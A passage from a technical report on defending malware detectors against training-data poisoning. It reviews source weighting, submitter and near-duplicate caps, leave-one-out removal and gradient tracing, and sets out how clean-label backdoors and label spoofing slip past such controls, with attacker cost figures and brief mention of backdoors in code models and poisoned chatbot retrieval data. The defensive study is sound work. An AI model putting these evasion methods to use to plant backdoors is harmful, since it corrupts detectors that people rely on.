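A partner with 480 confirmed labels and 20 overturned ones scores 0.95. A new partner with three confirmed labels and none overturned scores 0.62, although its raw proportion of confirmed labels is 1.00.

This formula treats a mistake from three years ago like one from last week. *Optimization with Multi-sourced Information and Unknown Reliability* (2025), which covers decisions based on several data sources but not malware, gives a rule that reacts faster. After each event, the rule multiplies the trust in each source by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the size of the source's latest error. It then takes part of the remaining trust from each source that erred and shares it among the other sources. A source with little trust can therefore recover some when others make mistakes.

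Source track records have several weaknesses against an attacker. A submitter can build a good record by uploading copies of popular programs, whose labels the vendor will always confirm, so the vendor should count only files it had not seen before. Clean-label poisoning never damages a record, because the poisoned files are correctly labelled and nobody has a reason to overturn their labels. Rare poison is also hard to find by checking. If one upload in a thousand is poisoned and analysts examine 1,000 at random, there is a 37% chance that none of those is poisoned. Poison this rare would also hardly change the submitter's overall record, since ordinary labelling errors are probably more common.

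The vendor also has to track the reliability of a file's sender separately from that of its labeller. If antivirus engines mislabel a file that a honeypot captured, the error should lower the engines' weight, not the honeypot's. An earlier section covered how to estimate the engines' weight.

### Konstantinov and Lampert's method

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, proposed a method that measures how much each source differs from a small reference set and gives less weight to the sources that differ most.

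The discrepancy measures how much a source differs from the reference set. It is the largest gap that any classifier of the type the vendor plans to train can have between its average error on the source and its average error on the reference set. If one such classifier is wrong on 5% of the reference set and 40% of the source, the discrepancy is at least 0.35.

Trying every classifier is impossible, so Konstantinov and Lampert use a shortcut for problems with two classes. They flip every label in the source, merge the source with the reference set, and train one classifier on the mixture. If this classifier does well on both parts, it agrees with the reference labels and contradicts the source's original labels, so the two sets are very different. If the sets are alike, an answer that is right for one part is wrong for the other, and the two error rates add up to about 1. The discrepancy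 is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates.

With a discrepancy for every source, the method chooses the weights by solving this problem:

```
minimise     Σ αᵢ × d(Sᵢ, S_T)  +  λ × √( Σ αᵢ² / mᵢ )

subject to   Σ αᵢ = 1   and   αᵢ ≥ 0 for every source i

αᵢ           = the share of the total weight that source i receives
d(Sᵢ, S_T)   = the discrepancy between source i and the reference set
mᵢ           = the number of samples from source i
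λ            = a number above zero that balances the two terms
```

Each file from source i then has weight αᵢ/mᵢ in the loss. The two terms come from an upper bound on the trained classifier's error, which Konstantinov and Lampert proved. They left out another term in the bound because it should be about the same for every source.

The first term is small when sources with a low discrepancy get most of the weight, and the second is small when the weight is spread evenly over many files. The quantity under the square root is 1 divided by the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted files that would give an equally precise average. If a vendor puts nearly all the weight on a few thousand files, the effective sample size drops sharply and the second term grows.

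When λ is very large, only the second term matters, and each source gets weight in proportion to its number of samples. This is the same as merging all the data and ignoring where it came from. When λ is close to zero, only the discrepancies matter, and all the weight goes to the source closest to the reference set. Konstantinov and Lampert usually include the reference set as a source, so with λ close to zero the classifier trains on the reference set alone. They choose λ between these extremes by cross-validation on the reference set.

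In the solution, a file's weight is proportional to how far its source's discrepancy falls below a cut-off that depends on λ, and files from sources above the cut-off get zero weight. Suppose four million files from trusted sources have a discrepancy of 0.02 and six million public uploads have one of 0.05. If λ is 60 or less, the uploads get zero weight. At a λ of about 84, each upload counts a quarter as much as a trusted file, and at about 167 it counts 56% as much.

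Konstantinov and Lampert first tested the method on reviews of 957 Amazon products, using a linear classifier to predict whether a review was positive. For each product, they used 100 of its own reviews as the reference set and 100 reviews of every other product as untrusted sources. The classifier was wrong on 28.9% of test reviews when trained with their weights, 30.1% when trained on the reference set alone and 31.2% when trained on all the data merged. The gain is modest, but no source in this test was deliberately corrupted.

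Their larger test used 37,322 animal pictures and 85 yes-or-no questions about the animals, such as whether one is black. They split the pictures into a reference set of 500 and 59 sources of 500, then corrupted some sources in one of six ways, such as shuffling the labels or blurring the pictures. The 85 questions and six corruptions gave 510 combinations for each number of bad sources. They counted a difference only if it exceeded the combined spread of repeated runs.

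With ten bad sources, the weighted classifier clearly beat one trained on all the data in 115 of the 510 combinations and matched it in the rest. With 50 bad sources, it was clearly better in 468. It never did clearly worse than a classifier trained on all the data or one trained on the reference set alone. When all 59 sources were bad, it matched the one trained on the reference set alone, which is the best possible result in that case.

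No test involved malware, and every classifier was linear. A very flexible classifier can memorise individual files, so it could fit the flipped labels of almost any source and the true labels of the reference set at once, which would give every source a high discrepancy. A vendor that uses boosted trees would probably have to measure the discrepancy with a simpler classifier.

The choice of reference set also matters, because the method cannot distinguish a corrupted source from one that is merely different. Malware is far more common among public uploads than on customers' machines, so even honest uploads would differ greatly from a reference set that resembles those machines.

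### Work since 2019

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) removed the need for a reference set in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*. Their procedure compares the sources with one another, keeps each source that has a small discrepancy from at least half of the others, and trains on those. They proved that if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sources, the error approaches the best possible as the number of samples per source grows, even if the attacker can see all the data and replace the controlled sources' files with anything.

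They also proved that merging the samples and ignoring their sources gives no such protection. An attacker who controls a fifth of the sources can, in the worst case, keep the error above about 3% in more than one training run in 20, however much data there is. This is a strong argument for recording each sample's source.

Two of their conditions are hard for a malware vendor to meet. Honest sources must draw from the same distribution, but samples from telemetry, uploads and honeypots differ widely. The guarantee also depends on the share of sources that are corrupted, not the share of files, so if a vendor treats every submitter as a source, an attacker who opens enough accounts can become the majority. Konstantinov and colleagues found that having many small sources need not help, because for a fixed share of corrupted sources, the error approaches its minimum only as each source supplies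 more samples.

Capstick and colleagues adjust each source's weight while a neural network trains. They keep a counter for each source. At each step the counter goes up by one if the source's recent average loss is well above that of the other sources, and otherwise goes down by one, though never below zero. The source's weight falls as its counter rises. With their default settings, the weight is about 0.79 at a count of 100, 0.42 at 200 and 0.07 at 400.

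This method needs no reference set either. It relies on networks being slower to fit wrong examples. Capstick and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, split into ten sources. When four sources had random labels, the method raised accuracy from 57.5% to 62.7%. When no source was bad, accuracy was 67.8% with the method and 67.9% without it. A source of correctly labelled but difficult files, such as a honeypot that catches unfamiliar malware, would also have a high loss, so the method might wrongly reduce its weight.

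Some recent work gives each sample its own weight. In *Decomposing A Neural Learner*, the model learns the probability that each sample's label can be predicted from its features and uses it as the sample's training weight. This could help with ordinary labelling mistakes. Backdoors are harder, because an attacker plants files so that a pattern predicts the label, and those files might get high weights.

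*Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to judge whether labels produced by a weak model are correct. The network learns from labelled examples and then scores labels in a related area that has no true labels. In one test, a weak model solved fewer than 5% of a set of competition mathematics problems, yet training on its most trusted answers worked nearly as well as training on correct ones. A vendor could try training a similar network on files that analysts have checked, then using it to score antivirus engines' verdicts. But the test had no attacker trying to make wrong labels look right, and a network that judges only labels would miss clean-label poisoning, where the labels are correct.

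### Why a few hidden files barely change the discrepancy

All the methods that score a whole source rely on averages. Suppose a source has six million files and an attacker supplied 6,000 of them. Even if a classifier gets every planted file wrong, its error rate on the source rises by at most 0.1 percentage points. The planted files can therefore change the discrepancy by at most 0.001.

Measurement error and ordinary differences between honest sources are both likely to be far larger than that. If the reference set has 10,000 files, chance alone shifts a measured error rate by up to about half a percentage point, which would hide the effect of the planted files. An attacker can also choose targets that resemble nothing in the reference set, so the set would provide no evidence about them.

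The same weakness appeared at much higher rates of corruption when Konstantinov and Lampert repeated their experiment on animal pictures with only some of each bad source's samples corrupted. The table adds up their comparisons with a classifier trained on all the data, for every number of bad sources from 10 to 59.

| Share of each bad source that they corrupted | Comparisons that the weighted classifier clearly won |
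|---|---|
| 100% | 2,621 of 3,570 |
| 50% | 1,087 of 3,570 |
| 20% | 4 of 3,570 |

Part of this decline occurs because mild corruption does less harm to overall accuracy, which leaves less for the weights to repair. But a targeted attack can succeed without lowering overall accuracy. In the example above, the corrupted share is 0.1%, which is 1/200 of the lowest rate in the table.

### A worked example with ten million samples

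Suppose a vendor trains on ten million samples, of which six million are public uploads. An attacker planted 6,000 of the uploads, a poisoning rate of 0.06%. The vendor cannot tell which ones, so it gives every upload a weight of 0.25 and every other file a weight of 1.

With uploads weighted at 0.25, the total weight is 4 million + 0.25 × 6 million = 5.5 million. The planted files have a weight of 0.25 × 6,000 = 1,500, or about 0.027% of the total. The weighting cuts the attacker's share by a factor of 2.2 rather than 4 because it also reduces the weight of the honest uploads, which dilute the planted files.

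To get back to 0.06% of the total weight, the attacker needs a weight of 3,300, or about 13,200 planted files, which a script that could send 6,000 can also send. The weighting also reduces the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², from 10 million to (5.5 million)² / 4.375 million, or about 6.9 million. The vendor therefore loses the equivalent of about three million files to make the attacker upload another 7,200.

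| Weight of an upload | Poison's share of the total weight | Planted files needed to restore 0.06% | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 6,000 | 10 million |
| 0.5 | 0.043% | 8,400 | 8.9 million |
| 0.25 | 0.027% | 13,200 | 6.9 million |
| 0.1 | 0.013% | 27,600 | 5.2 million |
| 0.01 | 0.0015% | 243,600 | 4.1 million |

A weight of 0.01 nearly removes uploads from training (the next section covers removing a source completely), but the attacker would still need only as many files as VirusTotal received every six hours in late 2021. Any given weight multiplies the attacker's cost by a constant factor, and uploading a file costs almost nothing.

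Poisoning may also still work with a smaller share of planted files. Yang and colleagues varied the number of files planted per target and labelled them with the verdicts of 13 engines. On average, 92% of targets fooled the poisoned detectors with 100 files per target, 83% with 50, and 56% with five. If a weight of 0.25 has roughly the same effect as dividing the number of planted files by 2.2, most such attacks would still succeed.

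### Caps per submitter

A cap limits the total weight that one submitter or one group of similar files can have, however many files there are. If the vendor gives any submitter at most 20 files' worth of weight, an attacker with one account gets no more influence from 13,200 files than from 20. The attacker would need 660 accounts to regain the full weight of 13,200 files. If the files were spread over six months, each account would send one every nine days, which looks ordinary.

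An attacker can defeat this cap with 660 false identities. The cap is still better than a weight alone, because the attacker has to create more identities, not just submit more files. It adds little protection if a script can open free accounts. If each identity needed a $30 licence, the attack would cost about $20,000, and the vendor could raise that cost further by lowering the cap.

A strict cap hurts large honest submitters most. A company that automatically sends 50,000 suspicious files would have almost all of them ignored. A gentler rule would give each submitter a total weight equal to the square root of its number of files, so the company would count as 224 files. But under this rule, an attacker who splits 13,200 files evenly among 660 accounts gets 26 times as much weight as one who sends them all from a single account. Any rule that gives large submitters less weight per file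 lets an attacker gain weight by splitting files among many accounts.

To apply the cap, the vendor also needs to know who submitted each file, but files that a partner passes on often have no record of the original sender. If the vendor treats each of these files as coming from a different person, the cap has no effect on them. If it treats them all as coming from one person, the cap discards almost the whole feed. A separate, larger cap for each partner is a reasonable compromise.

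### Caps per group of near-duplicates

False identities do not help an attacker get around a cap on near-duplicates, because the cap applies to the files themselves. Yang and colleagues' attack amplifies its effect by planting many slightly different variants of one file. If the 13,200 planted files consist of 132 groups of 100 variants, and the vendor counts each group as a single file, their combined weight falls by a factor of 100, to about 0.0006% of the total.

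To get around the cap, the attacker has to make the files differ more from one another. In a targeted attack, this conflicts with the need to keep them close enough to the target for the classifier to confuse them with it. The attacker can sometimes do both, because two files can have different similarity hashes even when the classifier treats them alike. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest finding similar files in several ways, including by hashes, file structure and learned representations, and limiting either the number of similar files or their weight in training. They did not test this defence.

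Joyce and colleagues used a strict version of the cap to build EMBER2024, although their aim was a varied dataset rather than protection from poisoning. They drew files at random from each week's first uploads and discarded any file at a distance of 30 or less from one already chosen for that week, as measured by Trend Micro's similarity hash, TLSH. This gives the first file chosen from a group of similar files a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0.

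Because the cap restarts every week, an attacker who uploads one variant a week could get up to 52 of them into the year of training data, though each would also have to be picked in the random draw. For common Windows programs, Joyce and colleagues kept only 15,000 benign files a week. Comparing every file with the whole year's selection would close this gap but would take about 52 times as many comparisons, unless the vendor used an index to find likely matches.

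Another problem with random selection is that if an attacker uploads an altered copy of a popular program and the copy is picked first, the rule discards the genuine program as a near-duplicate. A vendor with provenance records can avoid this by keeping the most trusted file in the group, or by dividing the group's weight among its files according to their sources.

The cap also discards some unrelated files. Joyce and colleagues chose the distance of 30 because an earlier evaluation found a false positive rate of 0.00181% at that threshold. The last file drawn in a week goes through about 50,000 comparisons, so if the rate applied evenly to every pair, that file would match 0.9 unrelated files on average. In practice, false matches are probably concentrated among programs that share large components, such as installers. A vendor with little goodware should check how much of it the cap removes,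 and could reduce the weight of suspected duplicates instead of deleting them.

The cap also improves the training set even when nobody is attacking it. A few old malware families fill the VirusTotal feed with minor variations, and counting each cluster once would stop them from dominating the loss.

A backdoor made from clean-label files is harder to cap. The planted files need to share only the attacker's chosen pattern, so they can be thousands of different harmless programs that no similarity hash would group together. The vendor can then rely only on the cap on each submitter and on how hard it is for the attacker to get more identities.

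## Testing a source by training without it

A vendor computes the discrepancy in the last section before training its detector, by comparing a source's files with the reference set. The vendor can measure the source's effect more directly by training two detectors, one with the source's files and one without them, and comparing their performance on the reference set. If the detector trained without the source does better, the vendor drops the source.

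### Judging one sample at a time

Researchers first used this test on single emails, to protect spam filters. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, called it Reject on Negative Impact. To judge an email, they drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random. They trained the filter on the 20 messages with and without the email, and counted how many more test messages it got wrong when the email was included. They averaged this count over five draws and rejected the email if the average was too high.

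The test distinguished ordinary spam from attack emails containing a whole dictionary, which train the filter to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. Training on one attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter correctly accepted by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these figures caught every attack email and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

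It failed when the attacker wanted to block a particular future email, such as a rival's bid for a contract, by sending spam that mentioned the rival's name. The bid has not arrived yet, so it is not among the test messages, and the filter may do no worse on those messages.

Testing samples one by one also works poorly for large training sets. A vendor would have to train at least one classifier per file, or 2.6 million for EMBER2024's training set, and one file among millions has almost no effect on the classifier. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), which includes an attack on an Android malware detector, points out that planted samples may do harm only in combination, so that each passes when the defender tests it alone.

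### Judging a whole group

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, removed groups of samples instead. Their team at IBM had networks of sensors in mind, where an attacker can tamper with some devices but not all. They group the untrusted data by one field of the provenance record, such as the device or the user account, and test each group in turn:

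```
R = the reference set
U = the untrusted data, grouped by one provenance field

for each group G in U:
    full    = train on U
    reduced = train on U without G
    if reduced is more accurate on R than full:
        mark G as poisoned
        remove G from U for good
```

The method needs about one training run per group. When it removes a group, the classifier trained without that group becomes the full one for the next test. The effects of all the poisoned samples in a group add up, so the test can detect poison that is too weak to notice in single samples.

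The attacker must not be able to forge the field used to group the files or control every group. The field must also gather the attacker's files into a few groups. If an attacker owns four accounts, grouping by account puts the poisoned files in four groups, but grouping by country could scatter them among thousands of honest files.

### Doing without a reference set

Baracaldo and colleagues also describe a version for vendors with no verified data. The vendor randomly splits each group in half between a training set and an evaluation set. For each group, the vendor trains one classifier with the group's training half and one without it, then compares the two on the evaluation set, excluding the group's own samples.

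They show why this last step matters with a small simulation in which each data point is a number *x* labelled 0 or 1. They drew 200 honest points around zero and labelled most of the positive ones 1, so the best dividing line is at 0. They then added points from a bad source, ten at *x* = 10 and twenty at *x* = 1, all labelled 0. (The paper gives the total as 240, but these counts add up to 230.) They put half of the points in each set.

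The classifier trained on all the data put its dividing line at 2.84. Training without the bad source moved the line to -0.20, close to the right place, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%. This happened because the evaluation set still contained the bad source's points at *x* = 1, with their false label of 0. The poisoned classifier labeled them 0, which counted as correct, and the repaired classifier labeled them 1, which counted as an error. When Baracaldo and colleagues also removed the source's points from the evaluation set, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%, and the test identified the source as bad.

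Two sources can still protect each other. *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, a follow-up by the same group, simulates source A, which shifts the dividing line, and source B, which places falsely labelled points between the true line and the shifted one. Removing A from both sets lowered accuracy from 89% to 78% because the repaired classifier misclassified B's points, so A looked honest. An attacker can also use B to make an honest source look poisoned, which could lead a malware vendor to drop a good partner feed.

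The test still catches B, so the remedy is to check every source again after each removal. With *k* sources, this raises the number of training runs from *k* to as many as *k*², or up to 10,000 runs for 100 sources. Even without collusion, the version of the test with no reference set helped only while less than 25% of the data was poisoned.

### The results on synthetic data and digits

None of the experiments used malware. Baracaldo and colleagues used a synthetic dataset with two features and the digits 4 and 0 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. All the classifiers were support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary as far as possible from both. Each simulated device sent either only poison or only honest data. This makes poison easier to detect with a group test than it would be if an attacker mixed planted files with harmless ones, as a real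 attacker can.

In the first test, two of twelve devices sent poison, which made up 200 of 1,000 training points and lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The group test began to help with about 120 reference points and was nearly as good as perfect filtering with about 280. An improved version of Reject on Negative Impact did poorly with every reference set size. On the digits, 90 reference points were enough for the group test to help, and 150 brought it close to perfect filtering.

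The next table shows the accuracy as the attacker controlled more of the ten devices, each of which sent 50 points. Guessing between two equally sized classes gives 50% accuracy.

| Devices sending poison | No defence | Testing single samples | Testing groups | Perfect filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.79% | 89.04% | 83.43% | 93.06% |
| 20% | 62.09% | 65.91% | 72.84% | 92.98% |
| 30% | 50.15% | 50.62% | 73.02% | 92.64% |
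| 50% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 83.25% | 92.47% |
| 70% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 56.29% | 91.36% |

When one device in ten was bad, the group test was worse than no defence. Baracaldo and colleagues attribute this to false alarms, since the test discards all of a group's data when it wrongly flags an honest group. Malware vendors usually face similarly mild poisoning, and dropping an honest partner feed might lose them goodware that no other source supplies.

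The paper is inconsistent about what happens when half the devices send poison. According to its text, neither defence improved accuracy when 50% or more of the devices were compromised, in a run with 100 points per device. But its table shows that with half the devices compromised, the group test reached 67.01%, 83.25% and 71.97% accuracy at 10, 50 and 70 points per device, against 50.00% with no defence. The different number of points per device seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The follow-up also used 100 points per device, with a revised rule for removing groups, and reported a benefit even with 70% of devices compromised.

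### Choosing groups of malware samples

The four sources are too coarse to use as groups in this test. In the last section's example of ten million files, an attacker planted 6,000 of the six million uploads, so training without any uploads would mostly measure the effect of losing the honest ones.

Grouping files by submitter better matches how an attacker works, but there are too many submitters to test each one. Suppose the ten million files came from 60,000 submitters and one training run takes an hour. Testing every submitter would take almost seven years of machine time, and most submitters would have too little effect to measure.

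Baracaldo and colleagues suggest a test that takes less computation for data with many groups. They choose 10 to 20 groups at random, train one small classifier on these alone and another on these plus the group being tested, and repeat with new random choices. A submitter's 300 files can noticeably change a classifier trained on 5,000. But a small classifier may not learn the same things from those files as the full detector, so the vendor should confirm a bad result with a full training run.

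A vendor can also test in stages. It might divide the uploads into 100 groups, run the test on each, then split each of the five worst groups into 20 parts and test those. That takes about 200 runs. The first groups should keep related submitters together, such as accounts that sent near-duplicates, shared a parent file or first appeared within the same few days. If the vendor assigned submitters to groups at random, an attacker's 40 accounts would end up in about 33 of the 100 groups, and removing any one group would leave nearly all the poison in place.

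The vendor can divide partner feeds by partner and week, which would isolate a short break-in like the one at the invented Partner 7. It can also test label sources this way, for example by training without the files that labelling rule 12 marked as benign.

### Making the comparison fair

Removing a group, like giving it a low trust weight, can also shift the balance between malware and goodware in the training data. Before comparing two detectors, the vendor should therefore set each one's threshold to give the same false alarm rate on the reference set's goodware.

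Removing a source can also shorten a neural network's training. *LoRIF* (2026), a study of how training data influences language models, notes that deleting data reduces the number of training steps if the number of passes over the data stays fixed. Part of any measured change then comes from the shorter training. The vendor can avoid this by fixing the number of steps instead.

Accuracy also varies by chance. The 2017 algorithm removes a group if accuracy improves at all without it, so it will sometimes discard an honest group by luck. In the follow-up, Baracaldo and colleagues first measured how much accuracy changed when they added or withheld a group's worth of verified data, over 20 trials. They then removed a source only if accuracy improved by more than the average of those changes plus one standard deviation. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 16% of honest sources would still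 exceed that limit. A vendor that needed to keep more of them would have to set a higher limit, which would miss more poison.

### Poison that leaves the reference set alone

The removal test assumes that poison lowers accuracy on the reference set. This holds in the 2017 paper, where the attacker wants to make the whole classifier unusable. It also holds when a partner's system has mislabelled a month of files, or when an attacker floods the training set with errors. But an attacker who wants one family of malware to pass can succeed without much effect on overall accuracy, as the figures in the next section show.

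*Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (2020) tested an attack on single families with the older EMBER dataset. With 1% of the data poisoned, accuracy on a targeted family that was absent from the training data fell to 39%. Suppose a reference set of 10,000 files includes 50 from such a family, and the classifier labeled 90% of them correctly before the attack. A fall to 39% would add about 26 errors and lower overall accuracy by 0.26 percentage points, which could pass for ordinary variation between training runs. If the vendor scored each family separately, the fall from 45 correct verdicts to about 20 would be obvious.

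Scoring by family works only for families in the reference set, and it exposes a backdoor only if the set contains malware with the attacker's pattern. Severi and colleagues had to score their poisoned detectors separately on clean files and on malware carrying the pattern. A vendor that already had such malware in its reference set would know about the attack.

### Tracing a missed file to its supplier

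Once a customer reports ransomware that the detector missed, the vendor has the test file it lacked and can retrain without each source in turn to see whether the verdict on that file changes. This works if one source supplied all the poison, but if two sources hold the same poison, removing either one leaves the other's copy in the training set.

*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) proves this for an idealised case. If some classifier can fit the clean and the poisoned data equally well, the best classifiers are the same for any nonzero share of poisoned data. Removing one of two sources that supplied poisoned samples changes only that share, so the detector keeps missing the file.

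They therefore looked for the culprit without removing anything. During training, each file pushes a neural network's settings in some direction, called its gradient. A planted file should push in much the same direction as the missed ransomware would if the vendor trained on it with the wrong label. Rose and colleagues save the gradients at intervals during training and score each source in two steps:

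```
similarity(file, missed file) =
    Σ over saved steps of  learning rate × cosine of the angle
                           between the two files' gradients

score(source) = the average of the source's k highest similarities
```

Averaging only a source's *k* highest similarities keeps its clean files from pulling down its score when only a few files are poisoned. The malware tests used *k* = 128. A copy of the poison in another source does not lower the score either, because each file's similarity depends only on that file, the missed file and the saved network.

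The malware tests divided EMBER files among ten data owners. One to four of the owners held the 6,000 planted files, which made up 1% of the training set. Rose and colleagues set the threshold so that their method would accuse about one in 1,000 innocent owners. They compared the method with approximate unlearning, which adjusts the finished network to make it undecided about one owner's files. The table gives the share of guilty owners each method identified.

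| Guilty owners | Clean-label backdoor, gradients | Clean-label backdoor, unlearning | Backdoor with false labels, gradients | Backdoor with false labels, unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 32.8% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 100% | 97.7% | 14.1% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 98.4% | 5.2% | 0% |
| 4 | 98.4% | 5.9% | 1.6% | 0% |

The result on the clean-label attack, which Severi and colleagues designed, shows that gradients can expose poison that checking labels cannot. Both methods did badly against the second attack, which put a fixed pattern into randomly chosen features, but the gradient scores still usually ranked guilty owners above innocent ones. A vendor could use the ranking to decide whose files to examine first, even when no score is high enough to justify an accusation.

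A vendor has far more than ten submitters, and the method assumes that fewer than half of the owners are malicious. Rose and colleagues designed it for companies that train a detector together without showing one another their data, which requires cryptography that takes a lot of computation. A vendor that holds all its own files can skip the cryptography, look directly at the files with the highest similarity, and use their provenance records to find the submitters.

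Adding sources one at a time might also expose accomplices. The vendor would train one detector on verified files alone and another on verified files plus one source, then check whether the second misses the ransomware. Other sources' copies of the poison could not interfere because they would not be in the training set. Baracaldo and colleagues suggested a similar test for heavily poisoned data in 2017 but did not try it. Adding one source at a time would fail if each accomplice held too little poison to create the backdoor alone. The vendor would also need enough verified files to train a usable detector.

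### Recent work on tracing

Much of the work on tracing since 2025 concerns language models. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) looks for planted texts in the database that a chatbot searches before it answers, not in its training data. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), on backdoors in programs that suggest code, notes that tracing methods for jointly trained models typically assume that somebody stored the gradients during training, so a vendor has to plan for this kind of tracing before an attack.

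Other recent papers measure how groups of data influence a model when there is no attacker. *GUDA* (2026), which covers image generators, calls retraining without a group the "natural gold standard" for measuring its influence and approximates it by unlearning. For poison, the proof by Rose and colleagues limits how far a vendor can rely on that standard. *Traceprop* (2026) adds up the influence of individual samples to judge each source. It beat a simpler method on datasets about credit, criminal reoffending and loans, but not on a fourth, a bank marketing survey that the researchers had divided into "sources" themselves. This suggests that the approach needs sources that really differ.

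None of these four papers tested malware, where some sources supply almost only malicious files and others almost only benign ones. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), which traces poison among devices that train a model together, found that two earlier tracing methods did worse on unbalanced training data. One was the gradient method that Rose and colleagues extended. Their tests gave every owner nearly the same mix of classes, so they do not show how well the method would work on a honeypot's files next to a software maker's.

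A vendor would need little space to store gradients. The malware tests saved 64 numbers per file at each of 20 points in training, and at that rate ten million files would need about 51 gigabytes. The larger obstacle is that many malware detectors are boosted trees, which have no neural network weights and so no such gradients to compare. A vendor could train a neural network on the same files as a stand-in, but its gradients would help only if it missed the same ransomware as the trees.

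## Which poisoning attacks the controls stop and which get through

Several research groups have poisoned the training data of malware detectors and measured the results. The detectors had no protections based on a file's origin, and the defences the researchers tried worked on file features, the training method or the finished detector. The results show what an attack achieves against a vendor that trusts its feed. We can only infer how the same attack would do against records, date checks, quarantine, weights and caps from the access it needs, the number of files it uses and the time it takes.

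The calculations in this section use the invented vendor from the section on weighting. It trains on ten million files, six million of them public uploads. It gives the public uploads a weight of 0.25 and the rest a weight of 1, and counts at most 20 files from any submitter. It also holds low-trust files for 90 days and releases a held file as goodware only after two later independent sightings.

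### Backdoors in harmless uploads

Severi and colleagues designed their clean-label backdoor for an attacker who can upload files and do little else. Their main experiment used the older EMBER dataset, with 300,000 malicious and 300,000 benign Windows programs for training. They put the attacker's pattern into 6,000 benign programs, 1% of the training set. They then added the pattern to malware that the detector had recognised before the attack, and tested whether the detector still caught it.

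An attacker who could change any property of the files cut a boosted-tree classifier's detection rate on that malware from 100% to under 3%. With a quarter as many planted files, the classifier still missed more than half of it. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average, so a vendor's usual tests would not reveal the attack.

A real attacker has less freedom, because the programs must keep working. With that limit, the two least subtle versions of the attack got 41% and 44% of the marked malware past the tree-based detector, while a version that imitates ordinary goodware got only 17% past. An attacker with no access to the vendor's detector could plan the attack on a substitute and still get about 45% past. In all versions, the attacker is assumed to know which file properties the detector measures. These are easy to find out for a public feature set like EMBER's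 and harder for a vendor's private one.

The imitating version is weaker, but the content filters could not detect it. The table shows how many planted files and how many legitimate benign files each filter removed from the training set for the trees.

| Filter | Blunt version: planted files removed, of 6,000 | Blunt version: honest files removed | Imitating version: planted files removed, of 6,000 | Imitating version: honest files removed |
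|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest (looks for outliers) | 6,000 | 11,184 | 204 | 8,927 |
| Spectral signatures (looks for a subgroup that stands apart) | 962 | 45,000 | 328 | 45,000 |
| Clustering (looks for dense groups) | 3,825 | 102,251 | 1,607 | 115,282 |

Checking the finished detector works better, at least against this attack. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022; not the Yang of the label spoofing study) tried a method that trains a second classifier to tell backdoored detectors from clean ones. The method needed 4,608 practice detectors, half of them deliberately backdoored. The classifier scored 0.919, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the researchers had set the poisoning rate at 4%, which probably made the backdoor easier to find.

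They then designed a backdoor that escapes this check. It protects only one malware family, since a malware author has no reason to protect other people's malware. Using 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, they poisoned 0.1% of the training set, about 100 correctly labeled benign apps. Depending on the family, 74% to 98% of the attacker's malware carrying the trigger got through, and the detector's overall F1 stayed within 0.003 of the clean detector's. An attacker who knew only a tenth of the training data did about as well with one of the three families tested (95%) and worse with the other two (75% and 49%).

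Severi and colleagues ran their marked goodware in a sandbox and scanned it with two antivirus products, and it kept its benign label every time. The only quarantine rule that hinders this attack is therefore the one requiring independent sightings, which forces the attacker to run each planted program on at least two customers' machines. A vendor that releases uploads as soon as their labels settle would let all of the planted programs through.

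The trust weight does little here. One per cent of the invented vendor's files is 100,000 programs, which make up 0.45% of the total weight even when each is weighted at 0.25. The strongest version of the attack needed only 0.25% to beat the trees more than half the time. The cap per submitter should help more, since it would count 100,000 files from one account as 20. The cap on near-duplicates should do almost nothing because the programs are so varied.

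The one-family backdoor is harder for every volume-based control to stop because it needs a tenth as many files. The vendor also has no marked malware to test with until the attacker releases some. After that, the vendor can use the provenance records to trace one planted app to the others from the same accounts.

### Label spoofing that makes harmless files look malicious

Lan and colleagues altered 160 harmless Android apps and uploaded them to VirusTotal. Every app was flagged, on average by 13 of 62 engines. The tool that derives malware family names from the engines' verdicts gave each app the family the researchers had chosen for it. As a control, they submitted 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and repacked without adding anything, and no engine flagged any of them. To avoid contaminating a collection that other people train on, they had VirusTotal delete the 160 altered apps and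 simulated everything after that.

The simulated attack targeted TikTok by adding copies of the app, labelled as malware, to the training set. The copies were altered lists of the app's features instead of real files. With five copies, or 0.015% of the training set, boosted trees flagged the genuine TikTok app in every run at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless apps. Their detection of real malware hardly changed.

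Attacking the trees took more copies at a stricter threshold. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which is closer to what vendors need, five copies never made the trees flag TikTok. Ten copies succeeded in 30% of runs, 100 in 80% and 500 in all of them. But two random forests trained on other features flagged TikTok in 80% and 90% of runs with only five copies at the same threshold.

The same method can weaken a detector overall, but it takes far more files. With 10% of the training set spoofed, the trees' detection rate at the strict threshold fell from 85% to 77%. A neural network was much more fragile, falling from 55% to 43% with only 1% spoofed. For the invented vendor, 1% means 100,000 spoofed files and 10% means a million. Damage this large shows up in any test on a reference set, and training without the source that supplied the files would probably identify that source. Weights and caps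 also work best against this attack because it needs so many files.

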